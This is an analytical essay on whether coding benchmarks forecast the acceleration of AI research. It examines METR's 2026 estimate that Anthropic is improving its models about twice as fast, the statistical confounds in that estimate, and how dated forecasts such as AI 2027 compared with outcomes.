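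A real superhuman coder would probably have some research taste, since models already design experiments well when someone gives them a problem and a score to improve. The calculation therefore gives a low estimate of how much the first superhuman coder would speed up research. Once coding takes no time in the 100-day project, further improvements in coding would add nothing, but people still spend 60 days on everything else. Halving those 60 days would double labour uplift from 1.67 to 3.3. Better taste would also reduce the number of chips each discovery needs.

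Coding benchmarks could thus give good warning of the superhuman coder but very little warning of later changes in research speed. If the first such coder is bad at choosing experiments, research might run 25% to 90% faster until AI learns to choose them well, and coding scores would not show how long that will take.

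## Evidence of acceleration inside AI companies

Amdahl's law and the formulas that account for scarce chips show how much AI could speed up research under different assumptions. In autumn 2026, METR tried to measure how much research had actually sped up at Anthropic.

### METR's assessment

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free model usage, which it used mostly for data analysis. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) notes that Anthropic could decline individual requests, and that METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased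 models.

On 5 November, AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR reached a narrower conclusion, with most of the team judging that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. They also guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for most of the acceleration by October 2026, perhaps 80%.

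AI was mainly helping people do research. METR reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life". One researcher said that coding up an idea used to take a day or two, which put people off some experiments, and that they now tried far more. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

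Readers can check little of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The redactions cover estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help other developers speed up their work. Publishing everything might not have settled the question, since METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence "had multiple plausible interpretations".

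METR also disclosed some problems with the process. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. One METR team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

In its public risk report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research significantly, though by less than a factor of 2. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below 2, and it considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated from the private version that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic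 risk from its mid-July models was low, but disagreed about the company's early warning threshold, which METR thought those models might already have crossed.

### From a slope to a speedup

The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. If Anthropic's models gained $b_1$ points a year before October 2025 and $b_2$ points a year afterwards, the speedup is

$$\frac{b_2}{b_1}.$$

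METR's main analysis estimates that Anthropic's models recently improved 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a set of LessWrong comments, puts the recent rate at about 29 points a year, which implies an earlier rate of about 15.

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. A larger problem is that a point near the top of the scale may represent less improvement than a point lower down. Suppose a company's best model scores 100, then 115 a year later and 144 a year after that. The gains are 15 and 29 points, a speedup of 1.9. If each point above 115 represents only 60% as much improvement as a point below it, the second gain is worth 17.4 points and the speedup is 1.2. When METR varied its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, its estimates of the speedup ranged from 1.1 to 2.9,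 and most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well.

The estimate also falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. The public evidence doesn't show which explanation is right.

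The baseline also matters, because METR thinks Anthropic's progress before late 2025 may have been unusually slow. Anthropic's safety policy uses a stricter baseline. As Cotra describes it, the company crosses its threshold for dramatic acceleration when AI is a plausible cause and progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. If that fastest rate was 18 points a year instead of 15, a slope of 29 would be only a 1.6-fold speedup. Anthropic wrote in a stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, while Cotra reads METR's findings as showing that it already has.

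The AI Futures Project's figure of 1.7 is an estimate of the speedup caused by AI alone. METR's figures lead to the same number. A speedup of 1.9 means 0.9 of extra progress for every 1 of ordinary progress, and 80% of 0.9 is 0.72, so AI makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. The result depends on both estimates:

| Total speedup | If AI causes 80% of the extra progress | If AI causes 50% |
|---|---|---|
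| 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.15 |
| 1.9 | 1.7 | 1.45 |
| 3 | 2.6 | 2 |

### One jump or a lasting change

A single large improvement can look like faster progress. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Claude Mythos Preview's scores, cites leaked information that Mythos belongs to a new class of models, larger than Anthropic's Opus models. If the extra size produced the jump in its scores, later progress could slow down again.

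Suppose a company's models gain 15 points a year on a coding benchmark, and a switch to a larger model in the middle of one year adds another 9 points to every score from then on. A straight line fitted to evenly spaced models from that year has a slope of about 28.5 points a year. This looks like a speedup of 1.9 times, even though the company's researchers are working no faster. The mistake would become clear the next year, when scores would rise by only 15 points.

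Unreleased models help because they extend the record beyond Mythos Preview. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks the internal models rule out a single jump with otherwise unchanged progress, though he grants that the public models alone could support that explanation. Adding the most recent internal models raised the estimated total speedup from about 1.7, the figure in Anthropic's system card for a Haiku model, to about 1.9.

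METR dated each model by when it became available to most Anthropic employees, so that released and unreleased models could be put on one timeline. Mixing public and internal release dates could create a false acceleration. If older models were dated by public release and newer models by internal release, which came two months earlier, a year of progress would appear to take ten months, a speedup of 1.2.

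dprkay used Claude Opus 5.5 to fit other lines to METR's graph. One version has a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one. If the slope changes ten weeks after the first Mythos model instead, to allow time for researchers to benefit from using it, the ratio is 1.69. These are rough calculations from a published graph, but they suggest that a jump explains some of the 1.9 and not all of it.

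Leaving out the Mythos models makes recent progress look even faster, at about 35 points a year. The smaller models can't keep up that pace for long, because they would soon overtake the Mythos models, which are gaining only 27–29 points a year. dprkay suspects that the smaller models are catching up partly because Anthropic can now train them on Mythos's output, a technique called distillation. A faster trend among small models is therefore weak evidence of a lasting change.

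### How much of the acceleration AI caused

The acceleration began before AI was an obvious cause. In a passage from April 2026 that appears in a Hacker News thread started by andsoitis, Anthropic attributed its faster progress to human research advances made without meaningful help from AI. METR also thinks factors other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025. If progress has continued at the same faster rate since then, AI's contribution must have grown about as fast as the original causes faded.

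That could have happened, but it would be a coincidence. dprkay suggests that the speedup was closer to 1.5 for much of 2026 and reached about 2 only recently. This would fit better with a growing contribution from AI, and it would mean that research was still accelerating in October. The scores are too uncertain to distinguish a gradual change from a sudden one.

Anthropic's staff did not agree on the causes of the acceleration either. Of the 11 researchers METR quotes, two mentioned hiring, and one of them considered it the biggest factor. Another favoured a cause unrelated to AI, which Anthropic redacted. Steady growth in staff would already have contributed to the earlier trend, so hiring can explain an acceleration only if Anthropic's research staff grew faster than before or the new researchers were unusually good.

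Reinforcement learning may also have made progress easier, so that the same amount of work now produces larger improvements, at least until researchers have found the easiest ones. Davidson thinks some of the recent speedup came from this rather than from more research effort.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. But training compute is different from the computing power researchers use to test ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that if AI made researchers faster, Anthropic would have had a strong incentive to give them more chips for experiments too. Using Greenblatt's model, he takes software progress to be proportional to

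$$L^{0.55}K^{0.45},$$

where *L* is research labour and *K* is computing power for research. If both double, progress doubles, and labour accounts for 55% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. Applying that share to METR's 80% leaves AI labour responsible for about 44% of the acceleration, in line with Tadepalli's conclusion that its share is below half.

He infers what Anthropic did from its incentives and doesn't have figures to confirm it. One could also reply that AI still caused the whole gain if Anthropic bought the extra chips only because AI had made its researchers faster. Separating the effects of AI labour and extra chips is still useful for forecasting, because a company can add much more AI labour as its models improve, but extra chips require money, electricity and time to build data centres.

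### What faster progress implies for staff

To estimate how much faster researchers must work if AI doubles the overall pace of progress, Cotra first separates better software from growth in training compute. Let *s* be the part of the old progress rate that came from software and *c* the part that came from training compute. If AI doubles the total rate without any faster growth in compute, software progress must rise from *s* to 2*s* + *c*, a factor of

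$$2+\frac{c}{s}.$$

The software speedup is a factor of 3 if compute contributed as much as software, or 2.5 if it contributed half as much. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the size and cause of the speedup. She then assumes that labour and computing power for experiments are equally important, which makes the labour uplift the square of the software speedup, or 4 to 9.

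Cotra raises her estimate to about 10 because faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner. She notes that this is close to the result of informal Slack polls in October 2026, in which Anthropic's employees estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work.

The poll supports METR's estimate under Cotra's assumptions but conflicts with it under Kwa's. Kwa used a simpler rule, in which progress rises with labour uplift to the power 0.55. Under that rule, a twelvefold uplift would make progress 3.9 times as fast, which is above the highest figure METR considered unsurprising. According to Brinsa, employees voted in the poll with emoji reactions, and METR treated the results as very loose evidence.

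### Surveys, code and experiments

Anthropic has published several other measures, and they give very different impressions of how much has changed.

| Measure at Anthropic | Result |
|---|---|
| Speed of training code after a model improved it | About 3 times the original speed in May 2025, 52 times in April 2026 |
| Success on the hardest, least-specified coding tasks | 26% in late 2025, 76% in May 2026 |
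| Code merged per person per day | 8 times the 2021–2024 level in the second quarter of 2026 |
| Heaviest AI users' estimates of their speedup | Median of 2 and mean above 3 in November 2025 |
| Staff survey on Claude Mythos Preview | 4 |
| Slack polls on the best internal model | 12 in October 2026 |
| AECI growth | 1.9 times the earlier rate |

The coding results come from Tom's Hardware, which notes that nobody has audited them. They show how much better Anthropic's models have become at programming, but a 52-fold improvement to one program is weak evidence about the whole research process.

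The amount of merged code is a more direct measure of actual work. In August, Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code merged into Anthropic's production systems, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). But Anthropic cautioned in *When AI builds itself* that the eightfold increase in merged code almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. Kwa based his estimate of labour uplift on the eightfold figure, but some of his colleagues at METR disagreed with his assumptions and conclusion.

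The staff estimates of 2, 4 and 12 aren't a trend, because Anthropic asked different groups of people different questions. In wunan's account of the November 2025 results, the mean was well above the median, which suggests that a few very high answers pulled it up. Even a single figure can be hard to interpret. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt suggested that a fourfold speedup could be defined to mean that Anthropic would be equally happy if its technical staff had no AI but got four hours of work done in every hour, including meetings and thinking. He considered a gain that large very unlikely.

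METR had already criticised a survey that Anthropic used in its February 2026 risk report to argue that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of automating research. METR objected to the small sample, the framing of the questions and the lack of more precise response options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as negative. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but mainly because of other evidence. It also warned that the report overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially accelerate research before fully automating it. METR found roughly this kind of acceleration at Anthropic that autumn.

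OpenAI's September and November reports mostly measure activity, such as experiments run and model usage. dprkay notes that model usage by a researcher at the 90th percentile roughly doubled between 10 July and 15 August, to $7,500 a day, probably at the prices OpenAI charges customers. Five more doublings at that pace would bring it to $240,000 a day within six months. Even if OpenAI's real costs are a tenth of that, usage can't grow that fast for long, and nobody would expect research output to grow in proportion.

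### The circularity problem

Coding scores rose quickly before AI research sped up, which is the order expected of a leading indicator. Time horizons had been growing faster since 2024, more than a year before the change in AECI. METR's assessment might therefore seem to give forecasters the test of coding benchmarks that had been missing.

However, the main public evidence that research sped up is also a rise in benchmark scores. If AECI includes many coding and agentic tasks, as Todd suspects, higher coding scores will raise it directly. Coding benchmarks would then appear to predict faster research because the evidence of faster research comes from the same kind of test.

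Suppose a company's models improve by 15 points in each of two years. In the second year, the company also trains them on tasks that resemble the tests, which adds another 14 points to their index score and makes their time horizons grow faster. The company's researchers make no faster progress on anything outside the tests, but an analyst would conclude that coding scores correctly predicted a 1.9-fold acceleration in research.

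If the index excluded coding benchmarks, forecasters could check whether coding scores predict later gains in other fields. But training on checkable tasks could raise scores both in coding and in other fields, such as mathematics. Benchmark designers also respond to new models by writing harder tests, and companies respond by training for those tests. dprkay suggests this might make scores follow straight lines even if the underlying ability doesn't. METR warns that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, so a few difficult tests may have a large effect on the newest scores.

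METR's judgement is less circular than the public evidence because its staff also saw internal measures of research progress. Outsiders can take METR's confidence into account, but they can't use the redacted data to check how well coding scores predicted the result.

Revenue data don't come from benchmarks, but they are a poor measure of research speed because revenue also depends on sales and prices. Todd found that combined revenue at leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing eightfold a year in the part of 2026 he examined. Anthropic had been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI three- to fourfold, so combined growth would have sped up as Anthropic became a larger part of the total, even if neither company grew any faster.

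### Whether pretraining loss would work better

Pretraining loss, on which OpenAI published figures in November 2026, is a more promising measure. During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in a large body of text. Its loss on *N* tokens is

$$\mathcal{L}=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Lower is better. With natural logarithms, a model that always gives the right token a probability of 25% has a loss of 1.39, and one that always gives it 50% has a loss of 0.69.

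To measure research speed, researchers can work out a new method's compute multiplier by comparing how much computing power it and an older method need to reach the same loss on the same text. They can't use the loss alone, because a company can lower it by using more chips. If multipliers used to double every 12 months and now double every six, pretraining research would be progressing twice as fast, regardless of how the company's coding scores had changed.

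This makes pretraining loss a better test of coding benchmarks than AECI is. Training a finished model to pass programming tests doesn't make the next model's pretraining more efficient, so if compute multipliers grew faster after coding scores rose, that would be evidence that better coding had helped researchers. The faster growth could also have come from extra chips or staff, so forecasters would need those figures too.

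However, pretraining loss is a worse measure of overall progress because it leaves out improvements in reinforcement learning, which could make a company's models much more useful without lowering their pretraining loss. Different companies' figures are also hard to compare unless they use the same text, divide it into tokens in the same way, and have kept it out of every model's training data. Better pretraining methods may also take longer to reach a finished model than improvements made after pretraining. dprkay guesses three to six months longer.

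METR saw internal data on both pretraining and reinforcement learning, according to a passage quoted by Mowshowitz. Anthropic could make its acceleration much easier to check by publishing quarterly how much computing power its newest method needs to reach a fixed loss on a fixed set of text. Reporting this relative to an older method would avoid revealing how the new one works, but competitors would still learn how far ahead Anthropic was. Anthropic redacted its estimates of algorithmic progress from METR's assessment.

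## How the forecasts have fared

Anthropic's redactions prevent outsiders from checking how well coding scores predicted its research speed, but outsiders can compare dated forecasts with what happened. The AI Futures Project's median dates for automating coding are all still in the future, but the dates of many shorter-range predictions have passed.

### Predictions for 2025

The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares the numerical predictions in *AI 2027* with the results. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scores the median predictions from an AI Digest survey of 421 people.

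| Forecast | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*: SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| *AI 2027*: leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Survey: SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025 | 88% | 80.9% |
| Survey: RE-Bench (research engineering) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Survey: Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% |
| Survey: OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
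| Survey: FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Survey: combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

Both groups expected too much progress on SWE-bench Verified. *AI 2027* predicted that the best score would rise 13 points from 72%, but it rose only 2.5 points, to 74.5%. Flaws in the benchmark explain part of the shortfall. OpenAI's later audit implies that a model could score only about 84% without guessing hidden requirements or remembering answers. Both forecasts exceeded that limit, but the actual best score was still almost ten points short of it.

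The survey's largest errors were underestimates. The median revenue forecast was just over half the actual figure, partly because the survey gave people an outdated starting figure. Tripling the correct one, $6.4 billion, would still have produced a forecast that was too low, at $19.2 billion. Cotra, who came third in the survey, wrote on her blog Planned Obsolescence that she had been somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and much too pessimistic about revenue. This is the opposite of the usual complaint that AI improves faster on tests than in practice.

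In February 2026, the AI Futures Project estimated that progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, so 13 months of progress in the scenario took about 20 months in reality. The figure depends on how the predictions are weighted. Seven of the 15 were about computing power, and weighting them all equally raises the average to 75%.

How well *AI 2027* predicted time horizons depends on the version of the forecast. METR's 80% horizon grew 1.04 times as fast as in a central run of the *AI 2027* model, but 0.66 times as fast as in the graph its forecasters originally shared, which contained an error. By August, Lifland and colleagues estimated overall progress at 70–90% of the scenario's pace.

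### Forecasts that 2026 overtook

In January, Cotra forecast a 24-hour horizon by the end of 2026. She started from Claude Opus 4.5, which had a horizon of about five hours. Extending the trend since 2019 gave slightly less than 20 hours, and she raised this to 24 because growth might have sped up. She gave a 60% chance that the horizon would fall between roughly 15 and 40 hours. In February, Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of 12 hours, half her median forecast. By 20 November, the best models had horizons of about a working week on METR's longer tests, at the top of her range.

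Her revised guess of more than 100 hours now looks too high. Going from 40 hours to 100 takes 1.3 doublings, or nearly five months at METR's latest doubling time. The newest models would have to be far above the trend to reach 100 hours by the end of December.

Greenblatt revised his forecast in both directions. At the start of 2025, he gave a 25% chance that AI would fully automate AI research by the start of 2029. In August 2025, after a year without the large jump he had thought possible, he cut this to 15% and predicted that horizons would double every 170 days. Extrapolating from GPT-5's horizon that month at this rate gives about 16 hours in November 2026, or 24 hours using METR's revised figure for GPT-5, both well short of a working week.

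By April 2026 his estimate was back to about 26%. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) explains that he had underestimated how well AI would do on software tasks that need few new ideas and can be checked easily and with few resources. He had expected horizons on these tasks to be about four times as long as on METR's, and now thought they were about 20 times as long. An agent can write its own tests for such a task and keep correcting its mistakes until the tests pass, so a bad decision seldom ruins the result. In his own trials, agents did what looked like three to twelve months of useful work on each of two large software projects, though the code was of low quality.

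He may have been too optimistic about ordinary work inside AI companies. He thought horizons there were two or three times shorter than on METR's tasks, but OpenAI's later data suggest a roughly 16-fold gap at 50% success, or somewhat less after allowing for impossible tasks.

His estimates of the speedup from AI look low compared with METR's findings at Anthropic. *My picture of the present in AI* (2026) put the speedup in research engineering at 1.4 times at the start of the year and 1.6 times by April. In August, Lifland and colleagues cited his private estimate of 1.7 times for labour uplift across AI research. He converts labour uplift to overall progress by raising it to the power 0.55, which implies that AI was then speeding up progress by a factor of only 1.3, compared with the 1.7 that Lifland and colleagues inferred from METR's report in November. He had written for Redwood Research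 that he would substantially shorten his timelines if uplift proved much higher than he expected.

Forecasters outside this circle mostly expected even slower progress. Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) reviews 18 months of predictions, including his own. Most people on one forecasting panel expected the best 80% time horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, but it did in April. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes an earlier paper, which found that experts and superforecasters had also underestimated progress on three older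 benchmarks.

Todd blames his own errors partly on not knowing whether the faster trend since 2024 would last. He often chose a number halfway between the old and new trends, and the new one continued. Company leaders were the main group whose forecasts were too optimistic. In Todd's judgement, what they predicted within six months usually took six to 18 months.

### How the expected dates moved

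Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) later added a note to *AI 2027* saying that 2027 had been their most likely year for human-level AI, while their medians were somewhat later. The most likely year can be earlier than the median when a forecast has a long tail of late dates. Much of the commentary on *AI 2027* treats 2027 as their central forecast.

The milestone has also changed. Lifland's median forecast for the superhuman coder was 2030 when the scenario came out. The table shows the main forecasts since then.

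| Forecast published | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

Lifland's forecast moved from 2030 for a superhuman coder to early 2032 for an Automated Coder. An Automated Coder is easier to build, so the delay for either milestone was more than two years. That was still less than the three to five years by which the AI Futures Project changed its model's output in December. The older model had given December 2028, and Lifland had already set his own forecast later to allow for unknown mistakes in the model.

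In April the AI Futures Project gave two main reasons for moving its dates about 18 months earlier. Horizons were growing faster than it had thought, and Opus 4.6 impressed Kokotajlo enough that he lowered the 80% horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one. As a simplification, suppose the 80% horizon is three hours and the doubling time stays constant. A horizon of three working years (6,000 hours) is then 60 months away at Kokotajlo's old doubling time of 5.5 months and 44 months away at his new one of 4. Lowering the threshold to one year cuts this to 38 months, so the faster trend accounts for about 16 months of the 22-month reduction.

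FutureSearch, which had contributed a more cautious forecast to *AI 2027*, revised it less. Its *AI 2027 Update* (2026) moves the median for the superhuman coder from 2032 to 2031. FutureSearch based the change less on time horizons than on events that resembled the scenario, such as Claude Mythos Preview's hacking ability and Anthropic's dispute with the US government.

The August changes were small, about half a year for each forecaster. They may come partly from a change in the question. From August on, the group's dates assume that companies go as fast as is technically feasible. Before that, its forecasters differed on whether to allow for deliberate slowdowns.

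The change in November was much larger than it appears in the table, because a Superhuman AI Researcher needs research taste as well as coding ability. In August, Kokotajlo, the most optimistic of the group, had given a 50% chance of reaching that milestone before 2029. In November, Lifland and colleagues all thought it would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down.

### The November surprise

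Coding trends had shown little sign of such a change. METR's latest doubling time, published ten days after the new forecast, was 3.6 months, close to the 4 months Kokotajlo had been using since April. The group had instead revised its estimate of how much AI was already speeding up research.

In its earlier reviews of *AI 2027*, the group scored this speedup as behind schedule, mainly because it had lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping in early 2025. In the scenario, software research runs 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. The speedup of 1.7 that the group inferred in November covers all AI progress, but separating out training compute, as Cotra did, gives about 2 to 2.4 for software alone. Lifland and colleagues now put the world five months ahead of the scenario on this measure.

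Even Kokotajlo's version of the August model gave less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November. This case shows that the weak link between coding scores and research speed, often cited as a reason to expect delays, can also lead forecasters to predict dates that are too late. A forecaster who relies on a poor indicator should use a range of dates that is wider at both ends.

The group replaced its August forecast with several simpler ones and a filtered version of the old model.

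| Method | Expected Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extending the recent growth in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures for how much of its research AI automates | Late 2027 |
| Extending the labour uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Keeping only the model's simulations that match a 1.7-fold speedup in November | February 2027 |

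The February date is the least convincing. It comes entirely from simulations that were very unlikely under the model, and they could have reached a high speedup in a different way from what actually happened. When the group also required a speedup of 1.2 in May, the expected date moved later.

The forecasters wrote quickly and acknowledged that their modelling might contain mistakes. They examined both the model's parameters and its structure for the cause of their August error, but reached no strong conclusion.

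They also had to decide whether to distrust their model or METR. Suppose the model was right to give a speedup of at least 1.7 a 4% chance. Suppose also that METR's assessment would point to one half the time if it were real, and 10% of the time if the true figure were lower. After METR's report, the chance that the speedup was real would still be only

$$\frac{0.04\times0.5}{0.04\times0.5+0.96\times0.1}\approx 17\%.$$

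The forecasters instead took METR's result as evidence against the model. That is reasonable, since METR saw internal data and the model relied partly on staff surveys. But a large part of the November forecast therefore depends on one assessment, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3.

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with the direction of the change but puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He thinks many people were catching up on evidence they should have taken seriously months earlier, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already described how fast they were moving. If he is right, part of the November revision corrects an old mistake and is little evidence of what happened that autumn.

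### How much the record can establish

An accurate forecast of a benchmark score doesn't show that the score predicts anything else. The survey's median forecast for RE-Bench was almost exactly right, but AI could reach that score without speeding up research. *AI 2027*'s central path for time horizons was also close to METR's results, but Naam calculates that the scenario's horizons were over 100 times longer than those of OpenAI's agents at work.

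The survey results also don't show which side of the wider debate was right. People who expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030 scored about as well as those who expected it later. Epoch AI points out that someone can expect fast progress on benchmarks and still have long timelines because they doubt that benchmarks measure what matters. Such a person's forecasts of next year's scores would be much the same as Kokotajlo's or Lifland's.

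The forecasts are also much less independent than their number suggests. Cotra works at METR, whose data nearly all these forecasters use. The AI Futures Project helped Epoch AI and the AI Digest write up the survey, and Kokotajlo partly relied on Greenblatt's opinion when estimating coding uplift. If the errors of *n* forecasts all have the same variance and every pair has a correlation of *ρ*, their average is only as precise as the average of

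$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent forecasts. With ten forecasts and a correlation of 0.7, that is about 1.4. It is therefore unsurprising that Kokotajlo, Lifland and Greenblatt all moved towards later dates in 2025 and earlier ones in 2026, and their agreement adds little to the evidence they share.

Some forecasters have good long-range records. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) reviews a scenario for 2026 that Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. Kokotajlo correctly predicted that text predictors would become chatbots and then agents, but he was mostly wrong about politics and culture. *AI 2027* also wrongly predicted that China would centralise its AI companies by mid-2026. People pay attention to Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario partly because it turned out well, so a fair test would include everyone who wrote a scenario that year.

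A better way to test whether coding scores predict research speed would be to have many forecasters predict a measure of that speed, such as next year's gain in pretraining efficiency. All of them would see the same other evidence, but only a randomly chosen half would also see the latest coding scores. If that half did no better over several years, the scores would be adding nothing to what forecasters could learn without them.
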